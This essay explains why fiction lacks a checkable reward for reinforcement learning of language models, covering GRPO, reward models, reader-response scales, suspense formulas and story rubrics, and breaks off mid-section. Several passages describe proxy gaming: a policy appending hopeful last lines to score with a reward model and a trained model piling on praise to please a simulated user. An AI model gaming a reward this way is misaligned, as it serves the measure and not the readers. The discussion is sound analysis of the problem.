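# Why storytelling is hard to turn into a training objective for AI

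## How a language model is trained on a reward, and why stories lack one

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that score what a computer program does and adjust the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Companies that build large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, use it in the later stages of development. It has worked very well for mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. Storytelling is harder because a story meant to move readers or give them an hour's escape has no answer to check. Anyone who wants to train a model on stories must first find a number to stand in for whether a story achieved its purpose, and most of the difficulty comes from that number.

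### From raw text to a trained model

A language model's training begins with pretraining. Developers run a huge amount of text through the model, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model defines a probability distribution over texts. Given an opening, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and software draws one according to those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how one such model continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output correctly named George W. Bush, then moved on to Florida politics, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights, like a badly scraped web page.

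Post-training is everything that comes afterwards, and Lambert sorts it into three kinds of optimization. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, preference fine-tuning uses people's choices between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks. Imitation works token by token, raising the probability of the exact words in the example. The reinforcement methods score whole responses that the model writes itself. That is attractive for fiction because a person or program only has to recognise a better story, and nobody has to supply the ideal one.

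### One step of reinforcement

The model being trained is called the policy, and the number it gets for a response is called the reward. A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. When GRPO is applied to fiction, one training step works as follows.

The trainer picks a prompt and has the policy write several stories in reply, say four. A scorer gives each story a number: 2, 4, 6 and 8. The algorithm then works out how far each story stands above or below its own group, a quantity known as the advantage:

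A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of story i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The four scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make every token in the two better stories somewhat more likely in its context, and every token in the two worse ones somewhat less likely. A cap called the "clip" limits how much any one token's probability can gain from a single update. The trainer then picks another prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rather than four.

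This reward is coarse. A story with a wonderful second paragraph and a limp ending gets a single score, and training applies that score to every word. It takes many samples to distinguish the choices that raised the score from those that lowered it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences between scores count as much as large ones, which matters more for stories than for arithmetic. If the four scores had been 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, the advantages would be the same as before. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement techniques for reasoning models, counts this emphasis on differences within the group as a strength because it keeps the training signal usable even when rewards are rare. That seems fair when a checker returns only right or wrong. But when a scorer's 5.1 and 5.3 differ by little more than noise, the formula amplifies the noise until it counts as much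 as a real difference. Some versions omit the division, including the one that Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) applied to short fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*.

The training calculation is the same wherever the scores come from. In maths, the reward can be 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. *POLARIS* (2026) describes the same loop for long stories, with a large commercial-grade language model judging each story at every step on 16 core dimensions and two catch-all ones. The method carries over to stories fairly easily, but it is less clear what a high score means for a story than for a maths answer.

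### Turning choices into scores

People are bad at giving a story a 7.3 and fairly comfortable saying which of two they liked better. So trainers often collect preference pairs: two texts for the same prompt, with a label for the one the reader chose. The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each text has a hidden strength r, and that

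P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If story A has strength 1.5 and story B has strength 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, which means a reader should pick A about 73 times in 100. Strengths of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result because the formula uses only the difference, so a story's strength is meaningful only relative to another story's.

To build a reward model, developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train it on the pairs. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reader's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the reader chose A and 1.31 if the reader chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. After enough pairs, the reward model can score a story that no human has read. Its accuracy on fiction has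 to be measured, and the results vary.

The scores are relative, like the data they come from. As Lambert points out, the winning text in a pair only has to be better than the other, and both may be poor. The formula also places all texts on a single scale from weak to strong, so it cannot record that A suits one reader and B another.

### Keeping the model near its starting point

A policy that chases a reward with no restraint can wander into strange text, such as endless repetition or a sudden change of language, if the scorer happens to like it. The standard brake is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The trainer maximizes

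average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Software estimates the KL term by taking texts the policy has just written and subtracting each text's log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the policy. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference to produce a sentence, that sentence contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. The penalty gets large when the policy often produces text that the original model would almost never have written. The coefficient β scales the penalty, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

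Lambert derives an exact solution to this objective. The ideal policy gives each text its old probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The smaller β is, the more a difference in reward changes the probabilities. If two stories start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the one with the higher reward ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

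The solution also shows that this training reweights stories the model could already write. *DeepSeekMath* found something similar in practice. Reinforcement made the majority answer among several samples right more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. That finding came from one small model in 2024, and the result may change as companies use far more computing power for reinforcement.

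Some trainers drop the penalty altogether. *AgentMath* (2025) did so for mathematics, to let the model explore more freely. This is probably safe in mathematics, because an answer can be correct even if the text leading to it is strange. With stories, a judge may give a high score to strange text that isn't a good story.

### A request that no test can settle

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that turns "7 October 2026" into "2026-10-07". The trainer writes out twenty dates with their correct conversions, runs the function on them, and gives a reward of 1 if all twenty match and 0 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward. A function that only stored the twenty answers would also earn it, but the trainer can then test with twenty new dates, because everyone agrees on what a correct conversion is.

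A request like "write a story for someone who has had a bad week" is different. Software can check parts of the result, such as whether the story stays under a thousand words. Lambert gives a similar example, a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A short program can check the first letters, but not whether the poem is any good. Lambert also sets two other goldfish poems side by side, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better, a question with no answer key.

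*StoryAlign* (2026) attributes the difference to the lack of standardized solutions in writing. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the idea of a single ground truth meaningless for creative work. That seems a little strong, since almost anyone would call a story that breaks off mid-sentence, or lectures the reader on time management, a bad reply to the bad-week request. But there is no check that tells a decent story from one that actually helps. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended writing, from fiction to advice, so this is not a niche problem.

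Without a check, trainers measure something else. The candidates fall into four kinds, which for the bad-week story might look like this:

- effects on the reader: how the person feels before and after, by their own report or by some bodily measure
- features of the text: whether the plot holds together, whether the prose avoids cliché, whether the ending offers some hope
- ratings: four stars out of five, or a choice of this story over another
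- behaviour: whether the person finishes the story, asks for a second one, or comes back the next evening

A reward model can be trained to predict any of these, and a general language model can be prompted for a rough estimate. Both methods make the measurement cheaper, but they don't change what is being measured.

The words "target" and "proxy" keep the two sides apart. The target is what the trainer wants from the story, here that it does the reader some good. The proxy is the measurable quantity that takes the target's place. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. Lambert quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (In that sentence "target" means the thing people optimize, which is the proxy here.)

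Suppose that among stories people wrote for tired friends, those with a hopeful last line tended to get better ratings, partly because writers who earned their hopeful ending had done many other things well. The reward model learns to favor the hopeful last line because it is easy to detect, and the policy then learns to add one to any story. The original ratings were honest and the correlation was real, but it held for stories that nobody had written to score well with the reward model. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its examples and does worse on new ones. Here the policy also scores well on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects how good the stories are.

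### Vague, costly, or different for each reader

People often call story quality "subjective", a word that covers at least three difficulties that need different remedies.

One reason stories lack a reward is that the target is vague. A request for a story after a bad week leaves open whether the person wants to laugh, to forget the week, or to read about someone whose week was worse. Two trainers could measure entirely different things and both claim success, and more money or data wouldn't resolve this. Somebody has to decide what counts as success, for instance that the reader reports feeling less weighed down an hour after reading than before. That definition leaves things out, but it gives the trainer something to observe.

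Even once the target is clear, observing it may take too much human time. Suppose a run scores 1,024 stories per update, the batch size in *DeepSeekMath*, and lasts 500 updates. At ten minutes each, reading the resulting 512,000 stories takes about 85,000 hours, not counting an hour's wait after each one to ask how the reader feels. Professional judgments are scarcer still. The human-labelled core of the data Li and colleagues used was a little over 4,000 pairs from screenwriters. Money, sampling and good predictive models all help with this problem.

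Judging stories may be easier than writing them. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having small models write several stories per prompt and choose their own best through pairwise comparisons. The chosen stories beat stories generated in a single attempt, even with only two candidates, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. A larger language model, GPT-5.2, judged the results, so the test shows that a small model's picks tend to agree with a large model's. It doesn't show whether either model would pick the story that helps a reader after a bad week.

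The remaining difficulty is that the target differs between people, which neither a clear definition nor an unlimited budget would change. If 70% of tired readers prefer a light comic story and 30% a quiet, sad one, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gives the comic story a score 0.85 higher. A policy that trains hard on that score will drift towards comedy for everybody, and the 30% will get the wrong story every time, even though every measurement was accurate. With an even split, the two stories would get equal scores, just as they would if no reader had a preference. The obvious remedy is to give the scorer and the policy some information about who is reading. Even that has limits, because Lambert notes that one person's preferences can shift during a single labelling session.

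Low agreement between human judges, which Li and colleagues list among the drawbacks of human evaluation, can have several causes. The instructions may have left the judges guessing at what to look for. The trainer's budget may have covered only one hurried reading per story, in which case more readings would average out the errors. Or the judges may like different things, in which case averaging discards information the trainer needed. An agreement figure alone doesn't show which cause applies. Showing the same judges the same pairs a week later would help, because judges who repeat their own choices but still disagree with each other aren't being careless.

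## Measuring what a story does to its reader

The bad-week story's effect on its reader is the closest thing a trainer could measure to what the person asked for. To measure whether it "made her feel something," somebody has to decide which feelings count, who reports them, when, and what to compare them against. A reader who cries on the last page and one who throws the book down in anger have both felt something. "Escape" is just as vague. It could mean that she stopped thinking about work for an hour or that she went back to work in better spirits, and a story can easily do one without the other.

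### Being lost in a story

One widely used questionnaire measures how absorbed readers are in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this state "transportation" and define it as a melding of attention, imagery and feelings, all focused on the events of the story. After reading, people rate 15 statements on a seven-point scale, for a total between 15 and 105. Eleven of the statements suit any story, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally", and a few of these, like the one about a wandering mind, are scored in reverse. The other four concern vivid images of particular characters, so researchers have to rewrite them for each new story.

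Green and Brock developed the scale on "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Among 274 undergraduates, the answers were reasonably consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.76). Scores correlated modestly (0.24) with a general tendency to become absorbed in things. They correlated only 0.09 with enjoyment of thinking, which fits the idea that being lost in a story differs from analysing it. Green and Brock also wrote a dull version, in which a clown blowing bubbles gives the girl a fit of giggles. In a sample of 38 students, the average score was 73.94 for the murder story and 62.31 for the dull version.

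So the scale can distinguish a gripping story from a trivial one, but replacing a child's murder with a clown changed the average answer by less than 0.8 of a point per statement. The trivial version still scored above the scale's midpoint of 60. Two stories by the same competent model would probably differ much less.

The scale also doesn't measure whether the reader was glad to have read the story. One student's recorded reaction to the murder was "Horrifying". On two of the statements, a reader scores higher if the events seem relevant to her everyday life and if she finds the story hard to put out of her mind afterwards, but someone reading to escape after a bad week may want the opposite of both.

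Readers with different experiences can also get the same total score. Green and Brock found separate cognitive, emotional and imagery factors that correlated at only 0.21 to 0.41. *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives* likewise found that the scale measures more than one thing, and that its structure differs between text and film. A policy trained on the total could raise its score by adding visual description, whether or not readers cared about the characters.

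Highly transported readers of the murder story gave higher estimates of how common stabbings are, and they leaned towards restricting the freedom of psychiatric patients. Labelling the story as fiction made almost no difference. In a later experiment, instructions that made readers less transported also made them agree less with the story's implied beliefs, which suggests that transportation contributes to persuasion. A model trained to transport readers might therefore also become better at changing their minds, even if nobody intended it to.

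### What counts as a good escape

Stenseng and colleagues divide escapism by motive into self-suppression, which means using an activity to keep bad feelings away, and self-expansion, which means using it to gain good ones. In *Are There Two Types of Escapism?* (2021), they gave their questionnaire to 126 dedicated gamers and 191 students who used streaming services. The results supported the two dimensions in both groups, and among the gamers self-expansion was associated with positive outcomes. Stenseng's thesis, *A dualistic approach to leisure activity engagement*, linked self-expansion to well-being and self-suppression to negative feelings and poorer psychological adjustment. These findings are correlations, and may arise because unhappy people have more bad feelings to suppress.

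The model is hard to use in training because the reader's motive exists before she opens the book. She might read the same detective story to avoid thinking about her marriage or simply to enjoy her evening, and a score based only on the text can't distinguish the two.

Researchers also distinguish between pleasure and meaning, or "hedonic" and "eudaimonic" entertainment. *Entertainment as Pleasurable and Meaningful* (Oliver and Raney, 2011) developed measures of both over four studies. Some people mainly want fun, and some want to grapple with questions such as life's purpose. Wanting meaning as well as pleasure helps explain why people choose sad stories. In *Beyond Pleasure*, viewers saw the same sad but meaningful film with either a sad or a happy ending, and their hedonic scores changed with the ending. Rewarding a model for hedonic response would therefore also favor certain endings,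 presumably happy ones.

Suppose the reader with the bad week spends an hour on a novella about a man clearing out his late father's workshop. She doesn't hear her phone, cries twice, thinks about her own father and goes to bed subdued. The novella scores very high on the transportation scale. It succeeds as eudaimonic entertainment but fails as hedonic entertainment, because she had no fun. It also fails if she opened the book to stop feeling sad. A comic heist story might reverse most of these verdicts. Averaging the scores would give both stories a middling mark and hide that each was excellent for some purpose, so the trainer has to pick the purpose or ask the reader.

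### A formula for suspense and surprise

The most exact account of a reader effect comes from economics. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, treat a story as a gradual release of information and define both feelings through what the reader believes. Take a mystery with two suspects, a butler and a maid. Let p be the probability that the reader gives to the butler's guilt. It starts at 0.5 and ends at 1 or 0. A chapter is surprising if it has just moved p a long way. The moment before a chapter is suspenseful if the chapter might move p a long way, whether or not it then does:

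surprise of chapter t = (p_t − p_(t−1))²

suspense before chapter t = expected value of (p_t − p_(t−1))²

The reader in the model is Bayesian, meaning that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and understands how this author writes. Such a reader can't expect her own belief to rise in the next chapter, because if she did she would raise it now. It follows that the changes in different chapters are uncorrelated, and so their expected squares add up to the expected square of the total change. The total change is always 0.5, up or down, and 0.5² is 0.25. Ely and colleagues call this a "budget of variance". (They add up the squares for both suspects, which makes it 0.5.)

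If a book reveals the culprit in a single chapter, p, the reader's probability that the butler is guilty, moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1, a squared change of 0.25. Suppose instead that an early clue moves p to 0.75 or 0.25, a squared change of 0.0625. From 0.75, the ending confirms the butler's guilt three times in four, for a squared change of 0.0625, and clears him one time in four, for 0.5625. The ending's squared change averages 0.1875, so the two chapters again total 0.25 on average.

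Adding more twists doesn't raise the average. If p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, down to 0.1, back up to 0.9 and finally to 0, the squared changes add up to 2.25. One book can do that, but the average over everything the author might write has to stay at 0.25, a ninth of that total, so at most one book in nine can reach 2.25.

Ely and colleagues assume that a reader prefers suspense in moderate, regular amounts, so they apply a concave function, such as the square root, to each chapter's value before adding the values up. With the square root, spreading the 0.25 evenly gives a total of 0.5 for one chapter, 1 for four and 5 for a hundred. The total grows because the same revelation is spread over more chapters, not because the swings are bigger. They call this growth with length unappealing and suggest dividing by the square root of the number of chapters, which removes it.

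In a four-chapter book that follows a formula for maximizing suspense, the reader thinks the leading suspect is 75% likely to be guilty after the first chapter, then 85%, 93% and 100%. The chance that the leading suspect changes is about 15% in the second chapter, 9% in the third and 7% in the fourth. So 72% of such books never change the leading suspect, and their suspense comes from twists that could have happened but didn't. This makes suspense hard to score. If the reader's beliefs are known, surprise can be calculated from the finished book alone, but suspense also depends on the other ways the author could have continued the story.

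Some evidence from outside fiction supports the definitions. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested the definition of suspense with a task based on blackjack, and the players' behaviour supported it. In *Unscripted drama* (2019), Forrest, Tena and colleagues analysed close to 50,000 minutes of television audience figures for English football. Suspense, surprise and what they call shock, the gap between the odds before the match and the current odds, all helped to explain how many people were watching. An analyst can calculate the odds in cards and football, but in a story they exist only in the reader's head, and she may care about much more than who committed the crime.

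### A reader who never learns

Ely and colleagues also describe a temptation that matters for training. Their imaginary novelist, Mrs. X, has cast heavy suspicion on the butler and could thrill her readers by revealing in the last chapter that the maid did it. If she always does this, rational readers stop believing her early clues, and their beliefs don't change until the final page. She has to make the obvious suspect guilty in some books to keep surprise possible. In the three-chapter plan that produces the most surprise, half the books are effectively over after chapter two, and the reader's belief changes only half as much in those books as in the others.

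Reinforcement on individual stories would have the opposite effect, because stories with a late reversal would outscore straightforward ones and training would make the straightforward ones rarer. Human readers would learn to expect the reversals. A simulated reader with fixed parameters, which processes each story as if it were the first, would keep making the same wrong predictions. If every reversal moves its belief from 0.9 to 0.1 or back, each adds 0.64 to the sum of squared changes, and ten add 6.4. The rational reader's sum would still average 0.25.

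In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025) prompt a language model to act as a "gullible reader" of detective stories who follows surface clues, and they compare it with more capable readers. They criticize the earlier model by Ely and colleagues for not dealing with the tension between surprise and coherence, that is, whether the clues support the ending. They count a reader as strongly surprised if the story has misled her into doing worse than an even guess among the suspects. They prove that if the clues are sufficient to solve the case, a reader who interprets them well can't be strongly surprised. A good mystery gets around this because the same reader is misled on the way through and sees in hindsight what the clues meant.

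The surprise score is the share of points in the story at which the gullible reader picks the wrong culprit. Agatha Christie's Poirot stories averaged 0.642, Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories 0.342, and stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, 0.798. A trainer using this score as a reward would conclude that the model had already surpassed Christie, although people in the study rated the real stories well above the generated ones for fairness, coherence and enjoyment. The samples are small (ten Poirot stories, for instance), but this is the kind of error to expect from a gullible reader.

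Wagner and colleagues therefore also compute a fair-play score, the capable reader's accuracy minus the gullible reader's. A story without usable clues gains nothing, because it leaves both readers guessing. With human participants as the capable readers, Poirot scored 0.325 and Holmes 0.067. The fair-play score looks like a much better candidate for a reward, although Wagner and colleagues used it only to evaluate stories. However, the surprise score correlated at just 0.15 with how surprised readers said they were, and the strongest correlation for fairness was only 0.25.

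### Simulated feelings as a reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on simulated feelings, though for conversation rather than stories. Another language model plays a person with a life history, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model being trained, the simulator works out how that person would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. A fairly small model (7 billion parameters) went from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations and lost little of its ability in mathematics.

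Wang and colleagues call these emotion rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score through explicit reasoning steps, but no human emotion enters the calculation. DeepSeek-V3 played the user both in training and, by default, in the test, so the 79.2 mainly shows that the policy learned to satisfy DeepSeek-V3 in that role. The skill carried over to some extent. The trained model scored 62.1 in everyday chat, up from 37.8, and 59.6 with a more reserved and demanding simulated user.

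During training, the policy used much more praise and more expressions of deep empathy. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move towards genuine empathy, and they show that longer replies don't account for the gains. But the same pattern would appear if the simulator simply rewarded compliments, and distinguishing between the two explanations would require tests with real people.

Using the method for fiction would also require a different reward. A supportive conversation should leave the person feeling better, and RLVER ends a conversation as a failure if the emotion score falls to zero. But many good stories make the reader feel that bad, and some leave the reader feeling that way at the end. A reward for stories would have to depend on how the reader's feelings change over the whole text.

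*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) works with that rise and fall without using reinforcement learning. A language model estimates suspense or humour from 0 to 100 after each segment of a text. A small model, trained on human-written texts, predicts what the next score should be. A larger model then writes six versions of the next segment, and the system keeps the one whose score is closest to the prediction. Stand-up comedy shows why the system doesn't just maximize the score. An off-the-shelf model put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas comedians spend whole segments on setups that aren't funny yet. Training for the highest average humour would probably remove those setups.

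The method brought the score curves 12% to 35% closer to those of human-written texts. The same model chose the segments and measured this improvement, so it matters how well the model agrees with human readers. When its scores for two points in a story differed by less than 10, they did little to predict which one human readers would rate higher. For pairs of continuations more than 20 points apart, the majority of five readers agreed with the model 82.5% of the time on suspense and 72.2% on humour. Gaps of two or three points therefore mean little, but GRPO would amplify them.

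### Effects that arrive late

Some of what people value in a story takes years to appear. Someone may be irritated by a novel at twenty and later give it to her daughter. Green and Brock's scale includes a statement that the events of the story have changed the reader's life, but the students answered it in the same session, when hardly any of them could have known. Green and Brock also mention a place in the literary canon and best-seller status as measures of a text's quality. A place in the canon reflects lasting appeal, but it can take decades to earn. Best-seller status comes quickly, but they note that thrillers and romances reach it without necessarily being great literature.

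Reinforcement learning needs a score before each update. If each of 500 updates had to wait a year for readers' considered opinion, the run would take 500 years. The practical alternative is to train a model to predict that opinion from the text or from early reactions, using old books whose reputation is already settled. Reputation also depends on publishers, reviewers and school reading lists, so the predictor would learn their effects too. It would also run into the problem of the hopeful last line once a policy was trained to score well on it. Time spent reading is available immediately, but it measures engagement, which can differ from both enjoyment and lasting value.

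### Using a measure that leaves things out

An incomplete measure can still be a useful reward. Software tests don't check whether code is readable, yet training on them has worked very well for programming. Higher scores only need to mean better stories on the whole, among the stories the model is writing now. If its mysteries contain no usable clues, a fair-play score would be a good guide to improvement for quite a while. The transportation scale would be too, if the model's stories fail to hold readers' attention.

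This seems right for weak models and large differences. As the policy improves, the remaining differences become too small for these measures to detect reliably, while the incentive to exploit the measures' gaps stays just as strong. As a precaution, the trainer can use the measure as a floor, rejecting stories below a certain level of absorption and giving no credit for going above it. A story that has reached the floor then gains nothing from another reversal or another paragraph of vivid description. Aiming at a curve taken from human stories, as Li, Kapadia and colleagues do, limits the incentive in a similar way.

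Real readers can then check the result from time to time. If Green and Brock's 38 students split evenly between the two versions, their result implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 13 points. On that basis, a trainer would need around 300 readers per story for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two stories. That is far too many for every training step, but a company could afford it a few times in a run. Some of those readers should already have read a dozen of the model's stories, because they will no longer be surprised by a twist the model keeps reusing.

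## Writing down criteria for a good story

Measuring how readers respond to a story takes time and money, but a trainer has the text as soon as the model has written it. The trainer could therefore list what good stories have in common and score each new story against the list, which people who train language models call a rubric. Similar ambitions existed long before computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) quotes a literary theorist who declared in 1715 that nothing prepares a critic better than mathematics. Four years later, Jean-Baptiste Dubos took the opposite view, writing that people decide whether a ragout is good by tasting it, not by examining the proportions of its ingredients.

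### What a list of features can't settle

The philosopher Frank Sibley made this intuition precise in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can confirm that a novel has many characters and takes place in a manufacturing town. Noticing that the novel is tightly knit, or that its characters never come to life, requires what Sibley calls taste, meaning an ability to notice things rather than a set of likes and dislikes. He uses "aesthetic terms" for words that take taste to apply, such as "moving", "trite" and "sentimental". He accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on plainer features, since something in the words of a moving poem makes it moving. But he denies that any list of plain features, however long, can guarantee that an aesthetic term applies.

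He compares aesthetic terms with words like "intelligent". Being good at chess can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and enough facts like that make it undeniable. No such list of features guarantees that a vase is "delicate". It may be pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled and still be "insipid", because people associate almost the same features with both words. Some features don't even usually count for or against a particular quality. Regular metre and rhyme, for example, give one poem its power and make another monotonous.

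Rubrics for stories are hard to write because the same feature might help one story and hurt another. A rubric that awards a point for short sentences might suit a novella about a man clearing out his father's workshop, where they could convey a grief he can't put into words. In a comic heist story, short sentences might spoil the timing of the jokes.

Sibley's claim is limited in two ways. He allows negative rules, such as that a painting consisting only of pale blue and grey bars can't be garish. And his argument covers only the step from plain features to aesthetic qualities. He says only in a footnote that he would also deny that a work's aesthetic qualities settle whether it is good. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a criterion like "the ending feels earned", but "earned" is itself an aesthetic term, so applying the criterion requires taste.

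### Guessing from cues

The main reply to Sibley is that people draw aesthetic conclusions from descriptions every day. A friend describes the plot of a film, and the listener concludes that it is probably dramatic, or sophisticated, or bad. Kulka discusses this objection, which comes from the philosopher Eddy Zemach, in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*. Such guesses can be wrong, as can all judgments about the world, but the description still makes a correct guess more likely. Zemach imagines a snob with no taste who learns which cues go with delicate objects and which with coarse ones. The snob could sort them correctly without seeing the delicacy, just as a colour-blind physicist can sort red objects from green ones by measuring wavelengths.

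Sibley had imagined a similar man, who would often say the right thing but whose calculations could be ruined at any time by a slight change in an object. Kulka illustrates the danger with the *Mona Lisa*. If someone changed the line between her lips, more than 99% of the canvas would stay the same, but the air of mystery would be gone. One added sentence can spoil a story in the same way. If someone added "And so he learned that letting go is a kind of love" to the end of the workshop novella, a rubric covering its plot, setting, point of view and length would still give it the same score.

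Kulka argues that plain descriptions can support labels like "tragic" or "Gothic" and negative verdicts such as "boring", but not praise. He is playing devil's advocate and believes that aesthetic judgments can ultimately be justified.

The snob may be good enough for a trainer, since an imperfect reward can still be useful and the scorer doesn't need to understand delicacy. A scoring model also reads every word rather than a friend's summary, and Kulka accepts that a complete description, such as a word-by-word listing of a Blake poem, does determine the poem's aesthetic qualities. So an accurate scorer of stories could exist even if Sibley is right that no set of plain rules could do the same job. But the snob becomes less reliable once the vase makers find out which cues he uses, as happened with the hopeful last line.

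The difference between praise and blame suggests using simple rules to set a minimum standard, for instance by rejecting a story that repeats the same paragraph four times.

### Agreement without criteria

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile published the consensual assessment technique, which measures creativity without written criteria. A researcher has people make something, such as a story from a given prompt, and judges who know the field rate each piece for creativity. The judges work separately, and the researcher gives them no training or list of what to look for. If their ratings agree, the average becomes the measure. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that agreement removes the need for explicit criteria, and that the judges needn't know why they agree. In *A scattered CAT*, a critical review of the technique, Cseh and Jeffries note its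 reputation as a "gold standard".

A trainer can use the technique to check whether this month's model writes better stories than last month's. It is less useful during training, because the panel's ratings cover only the stories it has read, and nobody has written criteria for rating new ones. Agreement also shows only that the judges share a standard. Graduates of the same writing programme, for example, might agree because they had the same teachers. The judges are rating creativity, which a reader who wants comfort may not care much about.

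### Fourteen questions about a short story

For *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight people who write, study or teach fiction to list ways to measure creativity in a story. The eight revised their lists after reading a very short piece from *The New Yorker*. They produced 126 measures under four headings from an older psychological test of creative thinking: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The researchers merged the overlapping measures into 14 yes-or-no questions. One is whether the ending feels "natural and earned, as opposed to arbitrary or abrupt". Others concern pacing, clichés, subtext, and characters who exist only because the plot needs them. A story's score is the number of questions that get a yes.

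Ten other experts then applied the questions to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, leading models at the time, each wrote twelve of similar length from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts judged each story without knowing who wrote it, which gave 2,016 answers. The table shows the pass rates for five of the questions and the average for all 14. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between judges, and is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

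| Question about | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 22.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 0.27 |
| Ending | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| Originality of form | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 0.41 |
| Character development | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% | 0.31 |
| Subtext | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% | 0.66 |
| Average of all 14 | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% | 0.41 |

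The models are long out of date, so how the questions performed is now more interesting than the gap between the models and the professionals. Experts often disagreed about individual questions but mostly agreed about a story's total score, with a correlation of 0.69 between judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend using all 14 questions together. No question had a perfect pass rate even for the *New Yorker* stories, so none is a requirement for good fiction.

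The 0.69 is less impressive than it looks, because the sample mixed *New Yorker* stories with the output of 2023 chatbots. The *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 questions on average and the GPT-3.5 stories about one. Suppose judges could see that difference but had no shared opinion about which of two *New Yorker* stories was better. If each judge's totals varied randomly by about 2.7 questions around the average for each source, the correlation would still be roughly 0.69. A trainer usually has to compare several stories by the same model, and the study doesn't show how well experts would agree about those.

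Adding up the answers also assumes that a yes always makes a story better. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the question about diverse perspectives may penalize a story that keeps to one character's perspective, and that the question about originality of form may penalize a writer who works skilfully within a traditional one. They also warn that the panel's background in "highbrow" literary fiction may have introduced Western literary biases into the tests. The heist story might fail several of these tests and still be what the tired reader wanted.

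### How tone becomes a number of exclamation marks

The experts had to think about the story before answering, but some paid evaluation work demands much less. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (March 2026), the writer Jasmine Sun described talking to a "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human-labelled data. The evaluator's instructions were to count exclamation marks as a measure of tone and to grade fan fiction (stories fans write about characters from existing books or films) on its "factuality".

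This is one worker's account and doesn't show how common such instructions are, but a sensible manager could easily arrive at them. A client wants stories with the right tone. Two evaluators read the same story, and one finds it too excitable while the other finds it lively. The manager needs consistent labels, so she looks for a criterion that both will apply in the same way. Excitable writers tend to use more exclamation marks, so she sets a limit of three per page. The evaluators now agree almost perfectly, and the data appears much better.

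They have also stopped judging tone. "Get out," said quietly, can be more frightening than "Get out!", and a story for five-year-olds may need an exclamation mark in every other line. In Sibley's terms, the manager has replaced an aesthetic quality with a plain feature that often accompanies it. This replacement produced the high agreement between evaluators, so that agreement can't reveal the mistake.

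The factuality grade probably came from a rubric for answering questions, where it makes sense. For fan fiction, someone could reinterpret it as faithfulness to the original characters, but that would be a poor general rule, since many fans write to give the characters different lives.

### Unusual wording and creative wording

A far more sophisticated count has similar problems. Some researchers have measured creativity by how rarely a text's n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, occur in a huge collection of other writing. This measure is attractive for training because software can compute it for any story and it seems to penalize clichés.

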